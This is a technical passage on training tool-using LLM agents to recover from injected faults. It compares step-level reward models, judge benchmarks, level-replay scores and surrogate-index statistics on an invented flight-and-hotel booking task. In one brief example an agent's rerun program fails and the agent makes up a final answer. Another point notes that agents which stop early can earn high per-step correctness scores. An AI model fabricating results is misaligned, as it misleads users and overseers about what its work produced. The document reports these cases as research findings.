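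An unexpected fault makes the shortcut for progress inaccurate. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 0.60 when it calls the flight search, falls to 0.50 when the search times out, and returns to 0.60 when a retry works. The retry raised the chance of success by 0.10. But if the model did not predict the timeout, Q(t-1) is still 0.60, and the formula gives the retry a progress score of zero. A partial repair that brought the chance back to 0.55 would score -0.05. Both scores are too low because the formula counts the drop caused by the timeout against the agent's response. A trainer can avoid this by estimating V(t) after the error message arrives and before the agent acts, for example by averaging the promise of several possible next actions.

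### Rewards from probability ratios

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, obtain step scores without any step labels. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model on pairs of runs of the same task, one better and one worse. Training makes the better run more probable relative to the worse one. The score for a step compares this second model with a recent copy of the agent:

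r(t) = β log [ P_second(action | history) / P_agent(action | history) ]

The constant β sets the scale of the score. If the agent would retry the flight search with probability 0.2 and the second model gives that action probability 0.4, the score is β log 2, or about 0.69β. A positive score means the action is more typical of better runs than of the agent's usual behaviour. It does not mean that the step was correct, and it is not a probability of success.

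This approach works less well for comparing faults than for training an agent. The preference labels apply to whole runs, so training fits the sum of the step scores and never checks any single step's score directly. The copy of the agent in the denominator changes during training, so the same retry can get a different score later. If every run under a fault fails, there may be no better run to learn from. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another option, StepAgent, which infers step rewards from expert demonstrations and could suit a trainer who already has recordings of good recoveries.

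Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also use a probability ratio, but one based on how the run ended:

ρ(t) = P(action | state, final outcome) / P(action | state)

credit(t) = ρ(t) × discounted final result

The method estimates the numerator by putting the successful outcome into the agent's prompt and measuring how probable the action becomes. It approximates the denominator with the average of these scores over the run. An action gets more credit if it looks more probable once the outcome is known. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the method achieved 73.8% success on WebShop, compared with 66.1% for ordinary GRPO.

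Hindsight credit needs the final result, so it can't score a booking run that stops at call 10. It also can't separate good responses from bad ones in a failed run, because the final result is zero and every step therefore gets zero credit.

### Asking a general model about each step

A newer approach skips training the scorer. In *DM-PRM*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, send the log of a run to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task, given everything earlier in the log. They then turn each probability p(t) into a credit:

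credit(t) = (p(t) - average p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

The average and standard deviation cover all steps in all runs of the same task. Adding this credit to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate on simulated household tasks from 66.3% to 90.0% and on WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%.

The judge also distinguished between steps when every run in a group failed, a case in which the final results give GRPO no training signal. In nine groups of eight household runs, all of which failed, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in 21% of all steps but in 93% of the top-scoring tenth. A trainer could use such scores to look for useful behaviour under a fault that the agent can't yet overcome.

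The question needs rewording for faults. In the household version, the judge is instructed to answer "false" if nothing happens or if the step repeats an earlier one, so repeating a flight search after a timeout is likely to score badly even when one retry is the right response.

The group of steps that a step's score is compared with also matters. On WebShop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. When Fan, Zheng and colleagues compared every step with the overall average, the agent learned to buy less. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes within three rounds of training. They fixed this by comparing purchases with purchases and searches with searches. For the booking task, this means comparing a retry with other retries rather than hotel searches.

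Their judge is also given the run's final outcome. That outcome explained only 7% of the variation in the household scores, while the kind of step explained 39%, so the scores did not just reflect whether the run succeeded. But a run cut short at call 10 has no final outcome, so these results don't establish how well the judge would work on such runs.

### One retry with two different scores

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels a step +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral and -1 if it is wrong or harmful. Under its instructions to judging models, repeating a failed action without a meaningful change typically moves the label from 0 to -1. Suppose the search times out once, and at call 6 the agent repeats it unchanged and gets the flights. A judge that applies the instructions strictly would give that retry -1.

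With sampled continuations, the same retry gets a progress score of +0.10 if the agent succeeds in 50% of continuations from just after the timeout and 60% of those from just after the retry. In that case, the retry makes success more likely even though it breaks a rule about repetition.

A silent fault can reverse the disagreement. Suppose the search returns a fare that is 40% too low, and at call 6 the agent books non-refundable tickets within the apparent budget. The figures in both cases are invented:

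| Agent's action at call 6 | Label for correctness | Chance of success before and after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the timed-out search, which now works | -1 under a strict reading | 0.50 to 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Books on a wrong fare it had no reason to doubt | +1 | 0.40 to 0.10 | -0.30 |

The booking gets +1 because the judge's instructions limit it to what the agent could have known at that point. The chance of success falls because the real fare exceeds the family's budget. Correctness is the better measure of whether the agent responded sensibly, and the chance of success is better for measuring how much damage remains.

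### How accurately models label steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues built AgentProcessBench to test how well models judge individual steps. It contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. Five models of different strengths each attempted the same 200 tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several searches), GAIA (web research), the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and τ²-Bench (customer service).

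Two people with computer science training labelled every run. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To check for this influence, a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

Several of the labelling rules apply directly to faults:

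| What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|
| Identifies an earlier error and takes a suitable corrective action | +1 |
| Makes a reasonable call that fails for an external reason, such as a timeout | 0 |
| Repeats a failed action without a real change of strategy | -1 |
| Continues to build on its own earlier error | -1 until it corrects the error or starts an unrelated subtask |

Under the last rule, a single uncorrected mistake can produce a long series of negative labels. The series ends when the agent recovers, which is useful for a trainer looking at calls 6 to 10. But the number of negative labels mainly reflects how long the agent took to correct the mistake, not how many mistakes it made.

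The benchmark tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The best open model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same two measures.

The paper's reported label frequencies imply that about 63% of the steps are positive, so a judge that always answered +1 would get about 63% right. Several of the smaller models did worse. Even the strongest judges gave +1 too often, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they frequently marked as positive. This is a particular problem after a fault, when an agent often makes reasonable calls that fail or tests what still works. A judge with this bias would overstate how well agents recover.

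On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy also fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points, depending on the judge.

Counting positive steps can favor agents that give up early. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the lowest success rate of the agents tested but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks and so accumulated fewer errors. Similarly, an agent that abandons the booking at call 7 may have a higher share of correct steps than one that makes two mistakes and then repairs the fault.

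### Whether step scores add to outcome scores

Fan, Chen and colleagues also tested whether step labels help a judge choose the best of eight attempts at a GAIA task. The simplest method takes the first attempt that the judge predicts will succeed. Another takes the attempt with the highest share of positive steps. A two-stage method keeps the attempts predicted to succeed, then uses the step labels to choose among them.

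| Judge | Predicted success only | Share of positive steps only | Both in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to predicted success helped all five judges. For the three strongest, step labels alone did worse than predicted success alone, so the labels work better to supplement predicted success than to replace it. A majority vote among the attempts reached 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

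The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each one in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 53, so the test set probably had 53 tasks. If so, adding step labels gained one task each for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, three and eight for the Qwen models, and four for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking. The test also compares finished runs, whereas a trainer scoring faults wants to learn something from unfinished ones.

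When judges scored each step independently instead of carrying errors forward, the two-stage result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Carrying errors forward seems to help only if the judge can reliably follow an error through later steps.

### Choosing between a right and a wrong action

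*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, in which the judge sees the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Random guessing would score 50%. Some of the 984 pairs come from changing one action in a correct run. Others come from complete failed runs, where a language model found the first wrong step and proposed a correction. Three models then checked the pairs, and people reviewed some of the disputed ones.

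Among the general models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.1%, GPT-5 74.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.2%. Process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing scored 49% to 53%, so a scorer trained in one domain may be little better than guessing in another. The paper's own 4-billion-parameter model, trained on tool use with reinforcement learning, reached 78.6%.

On pairs from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the three commercial models scored between 40.8% and 45.9%, so they preferred the supposedly wrong action more often than not. Some of these errors depend on small details of the tools. For example, one file-copying tool accepts only files in the current folder, so the agent must change folder first. But two of the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were among the three models that checked the labels, which makes their scores below 50% hard to explain. The paper's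 own trained model reached 86.4% on the same pairs after training on others from that source, so it may have learned the dataset's conventions as well as how to use the tools.

The benchmark seems to predict practical value. When different judges selected from eight attempts, those with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains. Judges that scored below 50% often made the selection worse.

### The first irrecoverable step

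Finding the first error doesn't necessarily explain a failed run, because the agent may have corrected that error. Suppose an agent booking a family holiday searches for the wrong date at call 6, fixes the date at call 7, and buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong city at call 9. The first error is at call 6, but the run could still have succeeded until the purchase at call 9.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, call a step irrecoverable if the agent no longer succeeds from that point. They took failed runs with no success in 16 attempts, corrected a single step, and let the agent try again from there. Correcting the first irrecoverable step rescued far more runs than correcting a randomly chosen error.

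Their method, ELPO, finds this step by binary search:

1. Keep the first half of the failed run and sample a few new endings.
2. If any ending succeeds, the run was still recoverable at that point, so search the later half.
3. If all of them fail, search the earlier half.
4. Repeat until one step remains.

For the 55 calls after the flight search, this takes about six rounds instead of 55 separate tests. The trainer should also sample endings from the point just before the agent responds to the fault. If none of them succeeds, the fault may have made the task impossible, in which case the agent's response at call 6 did not cause the failure.

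The result depends on the agent and the number of samples. ELPO tries at most three endings at each point it tests. If the agent has a 20% chance of success from that point, all three will fail 51% of the time, and the search will wrongly treat the run as unrecoverable. A stronger agent might also recover from a state that this one can't.

In a test on failed competition mathematics problems, ELPO found the right step 66.8% of the time, compared with 47.4% for choosing the step where the model was most uncertain and 32.6% for choosing at random. Random choice scored that high only because the runs were short, so finding the right step in a 60-call booking would be harder. The tests mostly used predictable tools, such as calculators and code execution, and the paper acknowledges that noisier tools could affect the search.

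One of their examples closely resembles a loud fault. An agent wrote a program that produced no output, ran essentially the same program again, and then made up the answer 123, when the correct answer was 735. The first program from the agent trained with ELPO also timed out, but that agent then tested a smaller case and switched to a faster method. A first-error label would mark the slow program in both runs, although only the second agent recovered from it.

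### Choosing a scorer for fault recovery

The most practical starting point for judging the agent's response is to give a general model a question written for the fault. The question should include the retry limit for that type of fault and an instruction to use only what the agent had seen. The log given to the judge should therefore leave out how the run ended and, for a silent fault, the true value.

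Sampled continuations are the best reference for measuring the remaining damage. Running them at every step takes too much compute (a later section calculates how much), but a trainer can run them for a small sample of faults, starting just after the fault and again after call 10. These runs also help identify impossible faults and check whether steps that the judge rates highly make success more likely.

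A trained promise-and-progress model becomes more attractive once the trainer has many complete runs with faults. Those runs should include loud and silent faults, with some fault types held out for testing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of two models trained by imitation fell by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms on unfamiliar tool sets, while the model trained by reinforcement learning improved by 21.8%.

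Neither benchmark includes deliberately injected faults, so the trainer should also label a few hundred post-fault steps by hand. With 200 steps and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The trainer should report accuracy separately for neutral and negative steps, because a judge can score well overall by approving almost every step.

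## Turning step-level evidence into a score for a fault

To choose among 200 faults, a trainer needs one number for each fault, but recovery records and step scores describe individual runs. The trainer therefore has to run the agent several times under the same fault and summarise what happened in calls 6 to 10. Different summaries that look reasonable can rank the same faults in opposite orders.

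### Five scoring rules

Let n be the share of runs in which the agent notices the fault, r the share in which it repairs the damage, and p the share that end in success. Learnability, p(1-p), requires complete episodes. These five rules use only the steps after the fault:

| Rule | Formula | What produces a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of noticing | n(1-n) | The agent notices in about half the runs |
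| Variance of repair | r(1-r) | The agent repairs the damage in about half the runs |
| Noticed but not repaired | Share of runs with noticing and no repair | The agent sees the problem and can't fix it |
| Spread of step scores | Variance across runs of the average process-reward score | Some runs handle the fault much better than others |
| Mean surprise | Average absolute size of δ(t) | The predicted chance of success keeps changing |

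If every run with a repair also includes noticing, the third rule is simply n - r. The last rule uses the temporal-difference error:

δ(t) = reward(t) + γV(t+1) - V(t)

V(t) is the predicted chance of success before call t, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later results. In the booking task, the only reward comes at the end, so with γ = 1, δ(t) is the change in the predicted chance of success. If a retry raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.60, the surprise is 0.10.

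The trainer should calculate each variance within one task, then average over tasks. If the agent always repairs a timeout in one task and never in another, pooling the runs gives a repair variance of 0.25, even though neither task varies. Small samples also make variances too low on average. Foster and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by K/(K-1) for K runs, or 8/7 for eight.

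### Four faults in four different orders

The invented faults below all occur at call 5. In the harmful silent error, the flight search returns a fare that is far too low, and the real fare exceeds the family's budget. In the harmless silent error, the search returns the wrong aircraft type, which affects nothing the family asked for.

| Fault | n, r, p | Learnability | Noticing variance | Repair variance | Noticed, not repaired |
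|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Harmful silent error | 0.50, 0.30, 0.30 | **0.21** | **0.25** | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fault with no way round it | 0.95, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.95** |
| Harmless silent error | 0.50, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.09 | **0.25** | **0.25** | 0 |

Learnability ranks the harmful silent error first. The notice-but-not-repair rule ranks the unsolvable fault first by a wide margin, because the record looks the same whether only this agent can't repair the damage or nobody could. Excluding faults that a stronger model or a scripted solution can't overcome would put the harmful silent error first under this rule too. But a solvable fault that the agent never repairs would still get a very high score, even though the agent can't yet learn anything about it from training on final success alone.

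Repair variance ranks the harmless error first because the agent corrects the aircraft type in half the runs. The booking succeeds just as often when the agent leaves the error uncorrected.

The noticing variance can't separate the two silent errors, and false alarms distort it further. The reporting rates in Kraishan's trials give a variance of 0.20 for clean runs and 0.08 for timeouts, so this rule would rank a clean run above a timeout, even though a clean run has no fault. A trainer who uses this rule should first correct n for false alarms.

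### Weighting repair by its effect on success

Repair variance becomes more useful when the trainer also measures how much repair matters. Let s₁ be the success rate in runs with a repair and s₀ the rate in runs without one. The variance of the final result then splits into two parts:

p(1-p) = r(1-r)(s₁ - s₀)² + variance that remains among runs with the same repair result

The term r(1-r)(s₁ - s₀)² is the part of learnability associated with repairing the fault. For the harmful silent error, if every repaired run succeeds and every other run fails, s₁ - s₀ is 1 and the weighted score is 0.21. The harmless error scores zero because success is 90% whether or not the run repairs it. For the timeout, if only repaired runs succeed, s₁ is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, and the score is 0.07. The unsolvable fault also scores zero.

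This ordering matches the one learnability gives, except that the last two faults tie, because the difficulty of the rest of the booking no longer raises the harmless error's score.

The drawback is that estimating s₁ and s₀ requires some complete episodes, though a trainer could estimate them once for each kind of fault instead of for all 200 faults. The comparison should stay within one task, because agents may repair more often on easy tasks, which they would have completed anyway.

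Foster and colleagues prove that if the predictions V are correct and the reward comes only at the end, the expected squared surprises over a run add up to the variance of the final result. In the harmful silent error, the chance of success just after the fault is 0.30. It rises to 1 in the 30% of runs with a repair and falls to 0 in the other 70%, so the expected squared surprise is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², which is again 0.21. For the timeout, calls 6 to 10 account for 0.07 of the total variance of 0.16, and later calls account for the rest.

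Their proof concerns text generation, where all the randomness comes from the model's own choices, but tools add randomness too. If two fares are equally plausible, for example, the agent can only guess between them, and its predictions will swing when the correct one is revealed. As with progress scores, the measurement should begin after the error message. Otherwise the unsolvable fault gets a large surprise at call 5, when the chance of success drops to zero.

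The spread of step scores depends on the scorer. If the scorer estimates at call 10 how likely the run is to succeed, the variance of its estimates across runs is the same weighted repair score, provided that the calls up to that point show only whether a repair was made. If the scorer judges whether each step is correct, the unsolvable fault can get a high score, because some runs sensibly stop and others keep searching.

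Judging errors also add to the spread. A judge that mislabels 20% of steps at random produces a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.032 in a five-step average, even when every run handles the fault identically. That is about a third of the timeout's repair variance.

### Scoring game levels by surprise

Researchers who train agents in games have compared such scores for years. A program can generate an almost endless supply of mazes or platform-game levels, and the trainer has to decide which ones the agent should practise on. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each level from the surprises in the agent's latest run on it:

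score = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k-t) δ(k) |

T is the number of steps, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later surprises. If λ and γ are both 1, the inner sum is the final result minus the prediction at step t. The score takes little compute to calculate because it comes from a run that the agent has already made.

The reasoning behind the method was that an agent learns to expect failure on levels far too hard for it and success on levels it has mastered, so its predictions should be furthest off on levels at the edge of its ability. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the method raised average scores on unseen levels by 28% over random selection, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the games. Combined with an existing technique for altering the training images, it raised them by 76%. Other ways of scoring levels, including by plain one-step surprise and by the agent's uncertainty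 about its next action, helped in some games and hurt in others.

The method also had to deal with outdated scores. The best Procgen settings weighted each level by (1/rank)^10, so the top level got about 1,000 times the weight of the second. A tenth of the selection probability depended on how long ago the agent had last played each level. The gains appeared only when selection used both the score and its age. A trainer ranking faults also has to deal with outdated scores, since the agent's response to a timeout changes as it learns.

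Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, argued that absolute surprise can favour agents with erratic results. They wanted to estimate regret, the gap between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. Since the best possible result is usually unknown, they used two approximations:

Positive Value Loss = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k-t) δ(k), 0 )

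Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) = (1/T) Σₜ (best result so far on this level - V(t))

Positive Value Loss counts only the steps where things went better than predicted. MaxMC compares the predictions with the agent's best past result. Both performed well in mazes and car racing, and later methods adopted them.

### What *No Regrets* found

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested in *No Regrets* whether these scores identify levels of medium difficulty. They used a trained agent that steers a simulated robot by laser range readings, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Positive Value Loss correlated only weakly with learnability, and MaxMC didn't correlate with it at all. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to give higher scores to levels the agent had already mastered.

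Levels chosen with Positive Value Loss had an average learnability of 0.01 and a median success rate of 96%, and those chosen with MaxMC had 0.02 and 98%. Rutherford and colleagues then ran the agent on thousands of random levels, measured its success rate p on each, and kept the levels with the highest learnability, p(1-p). These levels had an average learnability of 0.22, and the resulting agents did better on their own worst levels in robot navigation and two kinds of maze task. Average success over all levels differed much less. Replacing MaxMC with learnability in the older selection methods improved those too, which suggests that the score was the main problem.

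They blame poor value estimates. The robot can't see the whole map, so it struggles to predict whether it will succeed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it predicts a 70% chance of success on every level from start to finish. With λ and γ equal to 1, the scores become:

| Score | Always solved | Solved half the time | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Absolute surprise, correct predictions | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
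| Absolute surprise, always predicting 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Positive Value Loss, correct predictions | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Positive Value Loss, always predicting 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| MaxMC, correct predictions | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MaxMC, always predicting 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | -0.70 |

With correct predictions, all three scores are highest for the half-solved level. With the bad predictions, absolute surprise is highest for the hopeless level, Positive Value Loss is highest for the mastered level, and MaxMC is the same for the mastered and half-solved levels.

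A silent fault creates the same difficulty. A value model given only the agent's log can't detect that the fare is wrong, so its prediction hardly moves in calls 6 to 10 and drops only when the booking fails at the end. The trainer can avoid this by giving the true fare to the value model, though not to a judge of the agent's behaviour.

In a follow-up test, Rutherford and colleagues gave the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. This did worse than p(1-p) but still beat the older methods in robot navigation and one of the maze tasks. A step-level score might therefore be useful even if it only removes mastered and hopeless faults, without ranking the rest precisely.

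### Why direct measurement may not win for tool-using agents

Rutherford and colleagues could measure success quickly because their simulators ran up to 25,000 environments in parallel on one graphics processor. In one maze task, finding learnable levels took 2.2 seconds per iteration, compared with 35 seconds for training. But running eight complete booking episodes for each of 200 faults would take 1,600 episodes and cost about $2,900 at the $1.84 per rollout that Kapoor and colleagues reported, and the trainer would have to repeat them as the agent improved. Even in simulation, a training run that measured success took about 25 hours with four robots on one map, compared with 18 for an older method.

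Better step-level scores can also beat direct measurement. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a score called Maximised Negative Advantage. At each step, it takes the highest predicted chance of success the agent reaches over the next few steps and subtracts the chance it ends up with. If finding a second search tool raises that chance to 0.90 and a duplicate booking then lowers it to 0.40, the loss is 0.50. The full score averages these losses over different time spans and over the whole run.

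The paper tested it on mazes where the agent has to find a key and open a door. These are the success rates on eight unseen mazes:

| How the trainer chose the levels | Success |
|---|---|
| Level replay with Positive Value Loss | 3% |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 29% |
| At random | 52% |
| Directly measured learnability | 68% |
| Level replay with Maximised Negative Advantage | 84% |

The two older scores did worse than random choice. Training with directly measured learnability also took longer, at 10 hours 48 minutes compared with 6 hours 53 minutes for level replay. Mead and colleagues suggest that looking only at the final outcome may miss what makes the key mazes difficult.

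The selection method matters as well as the score. MaxMC reached 72% when the trainer also created new levels by making small changes to high-scoring ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, MaxMC did better than the new score, and the agent trained on measured learnability never solved 18 of the 20 test puzzles. The failure of the older scores in *No Regrets* therefore doesn't rule out step-level evidence in general, but it does show that a trainer should check the predictions behind a surprise score before relying on it.

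Unlike these game agents, language-model agents trained with group-normalised methods have no value function, so a separate process reward model has to supply V. Such a model might predict success better than the robot's small network did, but the *No Regrets* experiments included no language models or tool faults.

*PACE* (2026) criticises both approaches, because errors in the value function carry over into value-based scores, and scores based on complete runs are noisy and take a lot of computation. It proposes measuring how much training on an environment changes the agent's parameters. Scoring faults this way would require at least a trial update for each fault, and a large change in parameters isn't necessarily an improvement.

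### Faults that the agent never overcomes

The case for step-level evidence is strongest when a fault is solvable but every run under it fails. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises learnability for giving a score of zero to difficult cases that the agent could still learn to solve.

A simple model from *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows how long a trainer might wait for a first success. If a task needs H correct actions in a row and the agent takes each with probability ε, a run succeeds with probability ε^H. The chance that a group of K runs contains at least one success is

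q = 1 - (1 - ε^H)^K

and the trainer needs 1/q groups on average to see one. Suppose recovering from a missing search tool takes five correct calls, each with probability 0.3. Only 0.24% of runs succeed, so with groups of eight, the first success takes about 52 groups, or 415 episodes. Until then, measured learnability is zero. Yet the agent makes the first correct call in 30% of runs, and about 94% of groups will contain some runs that make it and some that don't.

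There is evidence that this situation is common. In the training tasks for *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that 38% had no reward variance without partial credit. They therefore gave each failed run

0.3 × (required actions completed / all required actions) × repetition penalty

The penalty factor is normally 1, but it drops to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four. Training still excluded groups whose rewards were almost identical.

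The 38% figure supports the use of intermediate evidence in general more than recovery signals in particular, because the partial credit counts actions that the task requires, not steps that repair a fault. Some of these tasks may also fail for reasons other than faults. Each training group contained eight clean runs and eight noisy ones, and the untrained model failed about 36% of comparable held-out tasks even when every tool worked. Partial credit can also vary between runs when every route is blocked, so the trainer still has to check separately that a fault is solvable.

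A high step-level score doesn't by itself make a fault useful for training. If the agent earns a reward only for final success, a group of eight failures still produces no update, however differently the runs handled the fault. The trainer can make the fault easier, supply a demonstration or use the step-level evidence in training. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) gives credit to the promising early parts of failed runs. *TRCA* (2026) relies mainly on step-level supervision whenever all runs in a group have the same final result, including when they all succeed. *Selective Rollout* (2026) instead uses the state partway through the runs to predict which groups will end with identical results, so the trainer can stop them early.

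### Which rule suits which aim

| Aim | Rule | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Choose faults for training on final success | Repair variance weighted by (s₁ - s₀)², or learnability if complete runs are cheap | That repair raises success within the same task |
| Find skills to teach by demonstration | Noticed but not repaired | That the fault is solvable |
| Teach the agent to spot silent errors | Noticing variance, corrected for false alarms | That the error harms the result |
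| Compare faults that the agent never overcomes | Spread of step scores | That the fault is solvable and the spread exceeds judging error |
| Screen many faults from one run each | Mean surprise | That predicted success matches actual success |

The weighted repair score is the best default for most trainers. It uses the state of the booking service instead of a judge's opinion, and it gives zero to both harmless and impossible faults. It also gives zero to solvable faults that the agent never repairs, so the trainer should keep these and assess them by the spread of step scores.

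Pooling similar faults makes any of these scores more stable. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* does this for categories of reasoning problems, updating a running score after each training step:

new score = α × latest measurement + (1-α) × old score

The method then chooses higher-scoring categories more often while still sampling the others. For faults, a trainer could keep one score for timeouts in search tools and another for wrong prices, and update each whenever the agent encounters that kind of fault. A larger α makes the score track the agent's progress more closely but also makes it noisier.

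## Testing whether early recovery predicts final success

Scores built from calls 6 to 10 are useful only if the agent's behaviour in those calls predicts whether the family's holiday is booked by call 60. Researchers in medicine and economics have the same problem when they use an early measurement in place of a late one, and they have worked out when this is valid.

### When an early measurement can replace the result

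Let F be the fault, S the recovery signal, Y the final result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and X whatever the trainer knew before the fault, such as the task and the agent. The signal can replace the result if

P(Y = 1 | S, F, X) = P(Y = 1 | S, X)

Once the trainer knows how the agent responded, also knowing which fault it faced doesn't change the predicted chance of success. The fault must affect the result only through the signal.

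Repair fails this test for the invented faults in the previous section. When the agent leaves the damage unrepaired, the booking never succeeds after the timeout or the harmful silent error, but it succeeds 90% of the time after the harmless one. A trainer therefore can't predict a run's result from knowing only that the damage went unrepaired. Also recording whether the wrong value affects anything the family asked for would bring the record closer to meeting the condition.

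The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989 for clinical trials, where the final outcome can take years to observe. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his four criteria: the treatment must affect the final outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the outcome must be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. A surrogate can meet these criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, so a signal that predicts final success after timeouts may not predict it after wrong fares.

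The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why a correlation between surrogate and outcome isn't enough. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. From 1986 to 1989, the trial tested in more than 1,700 patients whether this saved lives. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths, because they had harmful effects that the count of extra beats didn't capture. Similarly, a fault can affect the final result without affecting the recovery signal. For example, an agent may recover perfectly from a timeout but use so many calls that it runs out before booking the hotel.

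Full independence is a very high and probably unrealistic standard, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, make it more plausible by combining several early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. For the booking task, the index would be

index = predicted P(Y = 1 | noticing, change of course, repetition, repair, task, agent)

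Averaging the index over a fault's runs gives a predicted success rate p, and from that a predicted learnability, p(1-p). Athey and colleagues tested an index of this kind on a job training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. Applied to faults, they are:

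- **No confounding of the fault.** Nothing else that affects success may differ systematically between runs with different faults. Injecting faults at random achieves this, except for faults that fire only when the agent calls a particular tool.
- **Surrogacy.** The early signals must capture the fault's whole effect on success.
- **Comparability.** The signals must predict success in the same way in the runs used to fit the index and the runs it is applied to. Training changes the agent, so this assumption becomes less safe with every update.

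Surrogacy can fail even when the fault acts only through the signals. If an unrecorded factor, most likely task difficulty, affects both early recovery and final success, the index overstates the effect of recovery on success. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) analyses this problem.

Predicting the outcome can also work better than maximising the early measurements. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a predictive index with 18 months of actual customer revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. But using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to treat did not detectably beat existing practice. A trainer should therefore fit a prediction of success instead of adding up signs of recovery.

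### Does noticing a fault lead to recovery?

In Kraishan's fault-injection trials, which provide the most direct evidence, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. At face value, noticing the fault made no difference to whether they recovered.

However, this comparison mixes different types of fault. Agents missed silent corruption most often, but it rarely changed the end state. The reported rates imply that it accounted for about two thirds of the unnoticed faults. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, which was the most damaging fault. Missing tools made up 23% of the noticed faults but 10% of the unnoticed ones, which lowers the recovery rate for runs in which the agent noticed the fault.

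With the type of fault held fixed, the odds of recovery (recoveries divided by failures to recover) were about 50% higher when the agent noticed the fault (odds ratio 1.51, p = 0.004). The mix of faults doesn't fully explain the raw result, though, because an odds ratio of 1.51 for every fault would give raw recovery rates of about 57% with noticing and 51% without. Chance could explain the gap between these rates and the observed ones, since agents missed the fault in only about 235 trials.

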